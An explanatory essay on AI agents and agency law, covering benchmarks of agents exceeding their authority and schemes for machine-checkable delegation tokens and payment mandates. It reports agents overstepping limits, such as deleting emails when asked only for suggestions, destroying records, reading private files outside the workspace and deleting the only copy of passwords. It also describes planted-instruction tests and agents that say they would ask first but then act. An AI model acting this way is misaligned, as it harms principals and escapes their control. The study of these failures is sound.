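In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare this problem to implied authority. They liken the principal's instructions to the specification of an objective. The legal rules on implied authority cover what the instructions leave out, and AI developers try to cover it through value alignment. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of requests with preferred responses, then adjust it using scores that reflect the judgements of people or of another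 model. Riedl and Desai think this training makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request.

In one of their examples, a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a carrier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal adds that the document must arrive by 10 a.m. and that the agent may spend up to $100, an agent that picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service is probably acting within its authority, given recent problems with the post. An agent that spends $150 exceeds its authority and may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

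That $50 is one point where the parallel fails, because an AI agent has no money to lose. The standards also differ, since developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless toward people in general, whereas implied authority concerns what one particular principal wants. General human values don't determine whether the toner firm would rather pay $60 more today or wait until Monday.

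Riedl and Desai accept that an agent may exceed its implied authority by accident because the right choice can change with circumstances. A grocery agent might reasonably assume that its user wants the best price, but when bird flu makes eggs expensive, it can't infer from this whether to pay the high price or come back without eggs. They expect existing payment systems to catch many of the remaining mistakes, since a card company declines purchases above the credit limit and a bank can often reverse a charge. These safeguards wouldn't do much about the substitute cartridges, because the order is within every limit and the firm can't dispute a charge it hasn't noticed.

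### AuthorizationBench

Agents in everyday use have already done serious damage that nobody authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which Replit's programming agent destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. Experiments can show more about when agents exceed their instructions.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to agency law and takes its definition of agency from the Restatement. In one example, a user named Emily asks an AI agent to suggest which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages, all of them unimportant. A test that checks only for harm would pass this agent, even though Emily asked only for suggestions.

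To measure such behaviour, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond a user's instruction, from online forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into what they call an authorization contract with three parts:

- the instruction, in the user's own words;
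- the completion criteria, which describe what finishing the task means;
- the out-of-authorization actions, a list of the things the agent did in the original case that the user had not authorised.

For the toner agent, the instruction might be "Find out which of our suppliers has the cheapest toner this month." The agent completes the task if it names the right supplier, and it oversteps if it also places an order. Zhang and colleagues judge the two results separately, so an agent can finish the task and overstep in the same run. The overstepping rate is the share of all runs with at least one listed action.

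They then made 242 more tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time, for a total of 286 across ten fields such as travel, finance and office work. Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep, and they list 14 kinds. Most are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an expired instruction still in the agent's memory, or an approved procedure that takes more steps than an unapproved shortcut. Two are malicious: someone plants an instruction to do the forbidden thing, or someone forges a policy or an approval.

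The agents worked in a simulated environment where they could commit the forbidden act but could also finish the task without it. A language model played the user and answered only when the agent contacted it. It agreed to proposals within the scope, refused those outside it, and never volunteered where the limit was.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting. They also used three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and keep it working step by step. Each of the 24 resulting configurations was run on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

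Another language model read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had overstepped. To check its decisions, a person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its answers, and the two agreed on 97. In one disagreement, the user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought this went beyond the instruction, while the language model treated the additions as context that didn't match the forbidden disclosure. A lawyer would call this a dispute about implied authority, because it depends on what someone who asks for dates to be sent would expect to be included with them.

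### What the agents did

The agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Agents overstepped their instructions in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate, so completing the task was no sign that an agent had kept to its instructions. Some agents overstepped and still failed to complete the task. In one run, the user asked for a target figure that was in the agent's own workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps before it finished.

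With all four models, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted instructions, while an old note or a tedious approval procedure doesn't look like an attack. If so, a forgotten note to keep ten cartridges in stock might be more likely to mislead the toner agent than a fraudulent supplier's page.

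In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped nearly as often when the overstep caused direct harm, such as a financial loss or a leak of private data, as when it didn't. Across 91 pairs of tasks, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Riedl and Desai had expected alignment training to make it increasingly unlikely that an agent given an innocent request would do overt harm.

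More reasoning didn't help overall either. The rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. A firm therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make its agent keep to its instructions.

One good run is also weak evidence that an agent will stay within its authority. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues gave each configuration the same 30 tasks three times. Agents finished within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, but did so all three times for only 63.6% of agent-task pairs. This matters for a toner agent that will do much the same job every month.

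Zhang and colleagues measured the 19.2% rate on tasks that came from known failures and deliberately put the agent under pressure. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them therefore holds only for similar tasks. An agent doing routine work might overstep much less. However, the true rate on the tested tasks may be higher than 19.2%, because the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list and missed any other overstep.

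Each run was also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the results are little evidence of how an agent would behave if it worked for months and gradually drifted from its instructions. The simulated user had a fixed purpose and always knew what to refuse, whereas a real manager might change her mind, give contradictory instructions or be unavailable.

### Does it help if the agent asks?

In 31.8% of the runs, the agent consulted the user before finishing the task. It overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for differences in model, harness, reasoning effort and field, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

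This association doesn't prove that asking caused the better results, because nobody randomly assigned agents to ask or not. Agents may have asked mostly when the limit was easy to notice, and they might have behaved well in those tasks even without asking.

The comparison is harder to interpret because "asked" means that the agent asked before completing the task, possibly after it had overstepped. Zhang and colleagues found 313 runs in which the agent both overstepped and consulted the user. In 214 of them (68.4%), every question came after the first overstep and so couldn't have prevented it. A question at the right time might therefore help more than the gap between 14.0% and 21.6% suggests. But sorting the runs by timing wouldn't prove a causal effect either, because an agent that oversteps early has little time to ask first. To test for one, researchers would have to make some agents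 ask and compare them with agents that had no such requirement, preferably with real users.

Tests with real users would also show the drawback of consulting them often. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the simulated user in 45.6% of its runs. A manager who receives that many questions about toner may start to approve requests without reading them, a risk that Zhang and colleagues also raise.

### Writing the limits down

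If agents go wrong because they have to infer the limits, a principal could state them. Qu and colleagues tested this with Overeager-Gen, which generates programming tasks that give agents opportunities to do too much. In one task, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of a working system's passwords. A careful agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. Three of the four products shown in this example deleted the passwords.

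The test used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran a model called GLM-4.6, it never overstepped with the statement in the prompt but overstepped 17.1% of the time without it. For two other models in Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

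Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can't measure how well agents infer limits if its prompts state those limits. The same result gives a principal a reason to state them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 76 scenarios were a hand-made pilot, and one model's rate when the limits weren't stated was 21.1% in one version of the pilot and 6.6% in another. A larger set of 500 scenarios randomly varied several features of each task, including how clearly the prompt stated the limits. In that set, the effect for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

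The harness, meaning the product around the model, mattered more in the larger set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, but the average rates for their harnesses barely differed, ranging from 18.1% to 19.7%. They gave every harness the same business tools and user to consult, which may have removed some of the differences that Qu and colleagues observed.

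Qu and colleagues used fixed rules to decide whether an agent had overstepped, and a person checked 50 of the results. The rules missed no oversteps in that sample, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can follow written limits. It tested three models on cases where a written policy determined whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. However, the cases were short and synthetic, and the policy always supplied an answer, whereas the firm's instruction to its toner agent doesn't cover substitute brands.

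### Saying and doing

Most of DelegationBench covers cases without such a rule. It consists of 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Pochampally distinguishes the two kinds of question because an agent that asks "Which of the two printers?" needs information, while one that asks "May I spend $60 more?" needs authority.

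Many scenarios come in pairs meant to differ in one feature. For instance, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent can either move a picture to the Trash or delete it permanently. Other pairs vary the user's request. In one, the proposed action is to move a meeting, and the user has asked either for that or only for a report on calendar conflicts.

The ten models that Pochampally tested treated this last difference almost as a strict rule. When the user hadn't asked for the action, they chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Three computer-science students who judged the same scenarios were less strict. Their share of votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and a majority still favored acting in eight of the twelve cases. Three students can't show how a court would rule, but their answers show a difficulty with the legal test, because reasonable people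 disagree about what a reasonable person would infer.

Every model chose to ask the user less often when it had to do the work itself than when it judged a proposed action. Pochampally tested this by giving the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and the option of asking the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

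Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. In the second test, the models had to work out the action themselves and answer in a different format, with no mention of permission, and any of these changes could have caused it. But a firm that tests its toner agent by asking "Would you check with us before buying a different brand?" should not take a yes as proof that the agent will check.

Even the judgements were unstable. Equivalent wordings of the same question changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. Agreement with the students was also a poor guide to whether a model responded to the features that the pairs varied. Pochampally wrote a crude rule based on certain risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

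When an agent did ask, it was more likely to act on the approval if it had asked only for permission. Pochampally answered every question with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then acted in 117 of 120 cases (97.5%) after a simple request for permission, but in only 75.0% of cases after a question that also asked for information. The toner agent would do better to ask "May I buy the other brand for $240?" than "Should I buy the other brand, and how many do you need?"

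### Failures that users report

Experiments show what agents do on tasks that researchers choose. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that users had in their own work. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, posted between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they identified 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 types.

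In about 7.5% of these descriptions, the agent acted outside the scope of its task, and in a further 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. Only 1.2% were complaints that the agent asked too often. In 13.0%, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. So despite the near-perfect scores in DelegationBench, agents in long, messy projects evidently do break some of the rules their users have written down.

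These percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail. People seldom post about a task that went well, and they are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating failures. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read a description of each failure they assessed. How often a type of failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to the share of these users who had experienced it. What the users could recall without help was no better a guide to that share.

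The same users tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice. This weakens the case for the toner firm letting the agent act freely and correcting its mistakes afterwards. A manager will probably notice if the agent flatters her, but she may not notice that a substitute cartridge voids a warranty until the printer breaks.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The four studies count different things, as the table shows.

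| Study | What the researchers counted | What counted as overstepping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Runs of tasks that put the agent under pressure | Any action on a list written in advance | 19.2% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | Runs of programming tasks in the larger set | Any action that met a fixed rule | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on product and model |
| Pochampally | Judgements about proposed actions | Acting where most of the students would not | 20.2% to 58.8%, depending on model |
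| Mittal and colleagues | Failures described by users | An act that the user thought was outside the task | 7.5% of reported failures |

Pochampally's percentages look the highest, but he calculated them only from scenarios in which most of the students would have held back, whereas Zhang and colleagues included every run. Qu and colleagues tested older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only on programming, so we can't tell from the gap between their figures and those for Claude Sonnet 5 whether agents are improving.

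The studies also draw the limit of authority in different places. Zhang and colleagues say Emily's agent overstepped because she had asked only for suggestions, but Pochampally's students might have let it archive the messages. A firm using the toner agent would first have to decide whether a $60 substitute counts as an overstep. It could then measure how often the agent oversteps by testing it many times with the firm's real instruction, simulated copies of the suppliers' sites and a shortage of the usual brand.

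## How can a grant of authority be written so that software can check it?

Most of the firm's instruction to its toner agent is easy to put into a form that software can check, because it consists of two supplier names, an amount and a date. But a supplier that wants to apply those limits must first know that an order comes from the agent and who the agent is buying for. If the agent works under a person's login, the supplier can't tell.

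### Impersonation

The purchasing manager could give the agent her own password for a supplier's website. The agent would log in and buy toner, and the supplier's server would record the manager as the buyer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for logging in online, calls this impersonation. If the agent orders $700 of toner, the supplier can't tell from its log whether the manager placed the order herself. The supplier also can't set a lower spending limit for the agent than for her, because it sees only one customer.

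The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against sharing logins with agents in an August 2026 post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026). @IT's Japanese report on the post, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, gives the reasons. In finance and health care, it can matter legally who carried out a transaction. Long-lived access keys are also dangerous because they may sit unencrypted in settings files and logs, where a thief can copy them. An agent with all of its user's permissions may also find forgotten credentials and use them to reach more systems.

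The alternative is on-behalf-of delegation, in which the agent has its own identity. The agent holds a credential, a digitally signed record of who may do what. A token is a short-lived credential that the agent sends with each request. The token's "sub" (subject) entry identifies the user who delegated the authority, and its "act" (actor) entry can identify the agent. The supplier can then record that the toner agent ordered two cartridges for the manager, and can block the agent from doing things that the manager is allowed to do.

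### From approval to decision

Such tokens usually rely on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another without handing over a password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that a traveller allows to read her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a way to confirm who the person is. With these two standards, a toner order could go as follows:

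1. The purchasing manager logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is.
2. A screen shows her which agent wants access and what it wants to do. She approves toner purchases until 31 December.
3. An authorisation server issues a token that names her and the agent and states the scope of the approval.
4. The agent sends the supplier an order for two cartridges and attaches the token.
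5. The supplier's gateway stops the order before it reaches the sales system. It checks that the token is genuine and current, then asks a separate rule-checking service whether the rules permit this order.
6. The service answers "permit" or "deny". The gateway passes the order on or rejects it, and logs both names with the result.

Engineers call the gateway a policy enforcement point and the rule-checking service a policy decision point. Keeping them apart lets a company change its rules in one place without rewriting every program that depends on them. The gateway also helps with older systems. If the supplier's sales software can't read a token with two names, South notes, the gateway can exchange the token for a simple key that the software accepts. The gateway's log would still show that an agent placed the order.

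These checks work only if the agent sends its orders through the gateway. An agent that clicks through the supplier's public website, as OpenAI's Operator does, bypasses the checks, and the site can hardly tell it from a human customer.

### What each signature proves

A digital signature is data calculated from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the document is true, or that the signer had any right to grant the authority described in it.

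South and colleagues propose three linked tokens for AI agents. The first is the ordinary OpenID Connect identity token. The identity provider signs it, so a supplier that trusts the provider has good evidence of who the manager is.

The second token describes the agent, with an identifier and sometimes details such as the model's known limitations. The user registers the agent with the identity provider, where a service can verify the token. A valid token establishes which agent is making the request, but not that the agent will behave well. To show why the details matter, South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal gives the agent the whole record, including a specialist's video that it can't process, and the agent produces a diagnosis without using the video. If the agent had presented a token listing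 this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

The third is the delegation token, which the user, here the manager, signs. It states what the agent may do and for how long, and it refers to the other two tokens so that nobody can attach the manager's approval to a different agent. The signature is evidence that the manager knowingly approved these terms, but not that the firm allows her to buy toner.

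One drawback of this design is that the identity provider can see which services an agent uses and build a profile of its user. South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium format that a recipient can check without always going back to one central provider. The holder can disclose only some of the entries in a credential. But the format needs extra work to match OpenID Connect at tasks such as renewing and cancelling tokens, so they expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

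### The toner grant as a record

South and colleagues recommend a structured permission language as the main safeguard on what an agent may do. Examples are XACML, which expresses rules about who may access what, and ODRL, which expresses what someone may do with digital content. Ordinary software can apply such rules with deterministic checks, which always give the same answer to the same input. South and colleagues don't consider it enough to write the limits into the agent's prompt, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" changes its meaning with context and an attacker can persuade a language model to ignore its instructions.

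These languages work best for limits on resources, such as files, accounts or suppliers, because someone can list those resources. They work less well for tasks such as "Keep the office supplied with toner", because nobody can list every step that the task might involve.

In the procedure that South and colleagues suggest, the manager can set limits without learning XACML. She writes them in plain English, a language model translates them into a structured record, and she corrects and approves the result. Their example is an agent that may read and change folders about "projectAlpha" but may not open financial folders. The model lists the folders the agent may access and those it may not, and the user checks the list. The user may still miss a mistake, especially in a long record, and an attacker might trick the model into writing a wider permission than the user wanted. The record can also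 go out of date when the firm adds folders. South and colleagues leave testing the accuracy of these translations to later work.

For the toner agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the software compares |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The firm's customer account | The account that will pay |
| Agent | The purchasing agent's identifier | The agent named in the token |
| Act | Buy goods that the supplier lists as printer toner | The type of request and the product category |
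| Suppliers | Supplier A, Supplier B | The seller's identifier |
| Monthly limit | $500, including tax and delivery | Spending so far this month plus this order |
| Expiry | 31 December, midnight at the firm's office | The time of the order |

The firm's sentence left open whether the $500 includes delivery, whose midnight counts if a supplier is in another time zone, and what qualifies as "printer toner". Writing the record settles these questions. For toner, the record relies on the supplier's own product categories, so if Supplier B files printer drums under toner, the agent may buy drums.

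The software permits an order only if it passes every comparison. For the monthly limit, the test is

*spending so far this month + this order ≤ $500.*

The record doesn't contain the first of these figures, so something else has to keep a running total. The check is only as accurate as that total.

### Three purchases

On 3 March the agent orders two cartridges for $180 from Supplier A, its first purchase of the month. The order passes every comparison, and the firm is happy with it.

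On 14 May the agent has already spent $290 that month and tries to order another $260 of toner from Supplier B. The total would be $550, so the software rejects the order. It would do so even if the office had run out of toner and the manager would have paid the extra $50.

By 20 December the agent has spent $180 that month, and Supplier A offers it a year's subscription to toner for $40 a month. The software permits the order because the firm is the principal, the agent is the one authorized, the goods are toner, the supplier is on the list, the month's total would be $220, and the grant has eleven days left. The firm now owes $40 a month for a year, and $440 of the $480 falls due after the agent's authority has ended. The expiry field limits when the agent may act, but not how long the resulting contract lasts.

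The firm could add a field that permits only single purchases. This would work if Supplier A's ordering system labels subscriptions. If the renewal clause appears only in the terms of sale, somebody has to read them. This is a semantic check, which can err because it requires interpreting meaning.

A new field also addresses only a problem that someone has anticipated. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. The usual product is unavailable, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The platform can show that the agent followed its substitution rule and stayed below the spending limit, but the user can still object that "the usual" didn't cover any of this.

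FBT Gibbons concludes that machine-readable permissions aren't the same as legal authority, which depends on what the principal communicated and how much discretion the agent had. This follows from the Restatement's test of reasonable belief. A court would probably treat the record of permissions as good evidence of what the firm wanted, but it would also consider the rest of the firm's conduct. In the subscription example, permissions and authority can differ because a reasonable buyer whose authority ends on 31 December would hardly believe on 20 December that the firm wanted her to commit it for another year.

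The merchant may have trouble with such a dispute too. FBT Gibbons points out that the customer may ask to reverse the card payment, and that merchants have built their defences against stolen cards and hijacked accounts. Proof that the login was genuine and the goods arrived doesn't rebut a customer's claim that their own agent exceeded its authority.

### Who can check the monthly limit?

Each supplier can check its own name, the product and the date, but it cannot check the monthly limit alone because it sees only its own orders. If the agent orders $300 of toner from each supplier on 2 June, each order is below the $500 limit, but the total is $600. The firm has to keep the total itself, or both suppliers have to consult a service that does.

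The firm may also want to hide the limit from its suppliers, because a supplier that knows the firm will spend up to $500 a month has less reason to offer a discount. With a verifiable credential, the agent could show that it is authorized to buy toner without revealing the amount. But then the supplier couldn't apply the limit, and the firm would lose the legal benefit of having disclosed it.

### Signed payment mandates

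The tokens described so far approve a kind of purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also links the approval to the contents of a specific purchase. As South described it in October 2025, AP2 uses two signed records called mandates. An Intent Mandate records the user's instruction, such as "Buy toner for the office printer from either supplier for up to $200." When the agent has found something suitable, the user reviews the basket and signs a Cart Mandate for it.

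Software links a signature to a basket with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a record. Any change to the contents produces a different hash. If the manager signs for two cartridges at $180 and the supplier then raises the price to $210, the hash of the new basket does not match the one she signed.

This is strong evidence of consent if the manager sees the basket. For tasks the user has approved in advance, the agent may produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. The manager has then signed the conditions but not the basket. If the conditions don't mention subscriptions, AP2 would allow the offer of 20 December, just as the toner record did.

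A valid mandate could also authorise more than one payment if somebody presents it twice. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues, who added a check to AP2 that lets a mandate be used only once.

### Looking up the organisation's own record

Suppose the manager's signature on a mandate is genuine, but last week the firm's director took away her right to approve purchases. Neither the signature nor the hash would show this. *Provable Authority* describes a protocol that checks the organisation's own record of who may approve what. ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment services, owns the protocol, and five of its executives wrote the paper.

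The organisation keeps a record of who may act, in what role, within what limits and with how many approvals. Every change creates a new version. An agent's grant refers to this record, and the system checks the current version before each payment instead of relying on the grant alone. A person can't give an agent more authority than the record allows.

In ChainIT's example record, a company called Acme lets Jane, its finance director, approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver for anything above $25,000. She may also delegate a smaller authority to a purchasing agent, which may pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month but may not pass this authority on.

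The agent never holds the bank credentials. It proposes a payment, and separate software decides whether to allow it. That software calculates a hash of the details, including the payer, the payee, the account, the amount and the currency. It then checks Acme's record and rules, sets aside the money, obtains any approvals and issues a credential that works once, for this payment only. Before the component that sends instructions to the bank sends this one, it recalculates the hash from the instruction. If someone has replaced the payee's bank account in the meantime, the hashes differ and the payment stops.

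The paper's final test joins ten conditions with "and", so a single failure prevents payment. Among other things, the agent must be the registered one, its authority must be valid under the current record, the system must have reserved the money, the hashes must match, and the credential must be unused.

Reserving the money solves a problem that remains even if the firm keeps its own running total. Suppose the toner agent sends two $300 orders at the same instant in a month when it has spent nothing. Two copies of the checking program might both read a balance of $500 and approve both. With reservations, the system handles the requests one after the other and applies the test

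*spending so far + amounts already reserved + this order ≤ limit.*

The first order reserves $300, and the second fails because it would bring the total to $600. In ChainIT's version, two requests for $4,000 each arrive when the agent has $5,000 of its monthly limit left, and only one succeeds.

If the agent proposes a payment it may not make alone, such as $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and a second approver must both approve the same hash. Their approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's limits. Leaving the limits unchanged also makes sense for the toner firm, because a manager who approves one $600 order in a busy month may not want the agent to conclude that $600 is now acceptable.

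Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of their design, so how well it works in practice is unknown. They don't claim it is fraud-proof. An authorised person can still approve a false invoice, approvers can conspire, the organisation's data can be wrong, and an attacker can take over a genuine agent while its key still works. Banks and card networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credential in their payment messages, so each payment system needs an adapter that enforces it.

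### Permission without legal power

Most of these records list the acts the principal permits, and software can stop an agent that tries anything else. Whether a permitted act changes the firm's legal position is a question of legal power, in Hohfeld's sense, and depends partly on facts outside the record.

The most important of these is the principal's own authority. An intern at the toner firm could log in, register an agent and sign a delegation token for $500 a month. All three signatures would be valid, but the intern can't give the agent a power to bind the firm that the intern doesn't have. ChainIT's protocol would detect this by checking the organisation's record. But that record is reliable only if the people who wrote it had the authority to do so, and a dispute about their authority may depend on a board vote or the company's constitution.

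A field that reads "may sign contracts" also doesn't show which formalities, if any, the law requires for a particular contract, such as a written authority, a witness or a notary. A digitally signed grant might satisfy a rule that calls for signed writing, but someone who knows the law first has to identify the rule and tell the software which contracts it covers.

A record can also let an agent bind the firm after the firm has withdrawn its permission. A token that still looks valid counts as a statement by the firm that the agent has authority, so a supplier who reasonably relies on it can probably hold the firm to an order the agent places.

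South and colleagues hope that verifiable delegation will reduce the need for apparent authority, since a supplier could check the agent's actual limits instead of judging by appearances. This seems right if the supplier receives up-to-date limits. But FBT Gibbons observes that a merchant may see only a request from an agent that a platform recognises, without the user's instructions. The merchant would then be relying on what the platform chose to show it.

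The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may give suppliers a reason to check. South and colleagues point out that the Act covers security procedures that two parties have agreed to use. If one party misses an error because it didn't follow the procedure, the other may be able to avoid the error's consequences. The toner firm and its suppliers could agree that suppliers will check the agent's token before accepting an order. If Supplier B skipped the check and accepted a $700 order, the firm could argue that it doesn't have to pay. Supplier B could reply that the order contained no error, because the agent meant to buy exactly what it ordered.

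### Where the standards stand

No standards body has settled on a common format for an AI agent's authority, though much of what such a format needs already exists. South judged in October 2025 that OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth, works well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. It works less well across organisations, or when the agent acts hours after the user has left. The toner agent works across organisations whenever it sends a token to a supplier. The firm could avoid this by routing every order through its own purchasing server.

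AuthZEN, a working group at the OpenID Foundation, was developing a standard way for a gateway to query a rule-checking service. Without such a standard, a firm that changes its rule-checking product may have to rewrite its gateways. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta had meanwhile begun to offer their own identity systems for agents, and South found that these worked together only to a limited extent.

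The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, already has several that help. One, DPoP, makes a stolen token much less useful, because whoever presents the token must also prove possession of a secret key. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request detailed permissions, such as permission for one payment of a certain amount. Work aimed specifically at agents was at an earlier stage in October 2025. It included a proposal for tokens that name both user and agent, and another, Web Bot Auth, that would let an agent identify itself to ordinary websites. Web Bot Auth would identify the company running the agent to a supplier's site, but would not show what the toner firm has allowed the agent to buy. The proposals were less complete in handling the problems raised by chains of several agents and by the withdrawal of tokens.

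NIST is adapting existing standards to agents. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), in which it asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity must contain and whether that identity should last or exist only for a single task. It received more than 600 responses. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

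The responses shaped ten principles that NIST published on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as checking the toner grant outside the model is meant to do. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

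NIST intends to close that gap with demonstrations in business and consumer settings, but the project was still "planned" according to the description of a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's final product will be a practice guide with example systems that NIST's laboratory builds from commercially available technology.

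## What happens when an agent passes its authority to other agents?

A credential that names one agent solves only part of the problem, because AI agents often divide their work among other agents. Kolt discusses AutoGPT, an early AI agent that could create other agents to help with a task. The toner agent might likewise create three sub-agents that the firm didn't choose: one to track Supplier A's prices, one to track Supplier B's and one to place urgent orders.

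### The rule against delegating

The common-law default is that a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), the English Court of Appeal explained that, as a general rule, an agent can't make a third person an agent of its principal. TheNigeriaLawyer reports that Nigeria's Supreme Court has adopted that explanation.

The rule protects the principal's choice of agent. A firm that hires a buyer has considered her skill and honesty, but not those of a friend she asks to stand in for her.

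The law allows exceptions where that reason is weak. An agent may delegate if the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal. Chest of Books' *Duty Of Agent To Obey Instructions*, an older American text, adds an exception for "purely ministerial" acts, which are routine steps that take no judgement and that nobody expects the agent to perform in person. The toner agent could let another program convert a price from euros. Choosing a substitute cartridge is not ministerial, because it depends on what the firm would want.

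Custom can also justify delegation. In a New Mexico case published by NMOneSource, a trial judge held that an insurer wasn't bound by the mistakes of a man named Kelly, because the insurer's agents had no power to delegate to him. The state's Supreme Court called this an error. It accepted that the maxim against delegation generally applies to insurance agents, but quoted a treatise that makes exceptions for usage and custom. If purchasing agents routinely create sub-agents, a court might treat a firm that deploys a purchasing agent as having accepted the practice.

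The default varies by country. According to Alburo Law Offices, Philippine law presumes that an agent may appoint a substitute, who then becomes the principal's own agent. A firm that buys across borders should therefore state whether its agent may delegate.

### When the sub-agent is a copy

Suppose the toner agent's three sub-agents all run on the same model as the toner agent. The firm chose that model, so it arguably chose the copies too, at least as far as the model's general abilities are concerned. If the firm tested how well the model reads price lists, the result is some evidence of how well a copy will do the same job.

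But the firm also chose its agent's instructions, tools and information, and a copy may have different ones. The manager's April note that the firm uses only the printer maker's own cartridges may be in the toner agent's memory but not in the copy's. Qu and colleagues ran the same model in different products and found that the surrounding software matters too.

Copies of an agent also tend to share its weaknesses, whereas a human buyer's stand-in would at least make different mistakes. The buyer also has a reason to choose her stand-in carefully, because she is responsible for what the stand-in does, but an AI agent with no money to lose has no such reason.

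Kolt asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that created it or to the human principal as well. If a sub-agent learns that a batch of cartridges leaks and tells only the toner agent, the toner agent may leave out the warning when it summarises the day's messages for the manager.

### Attenuation

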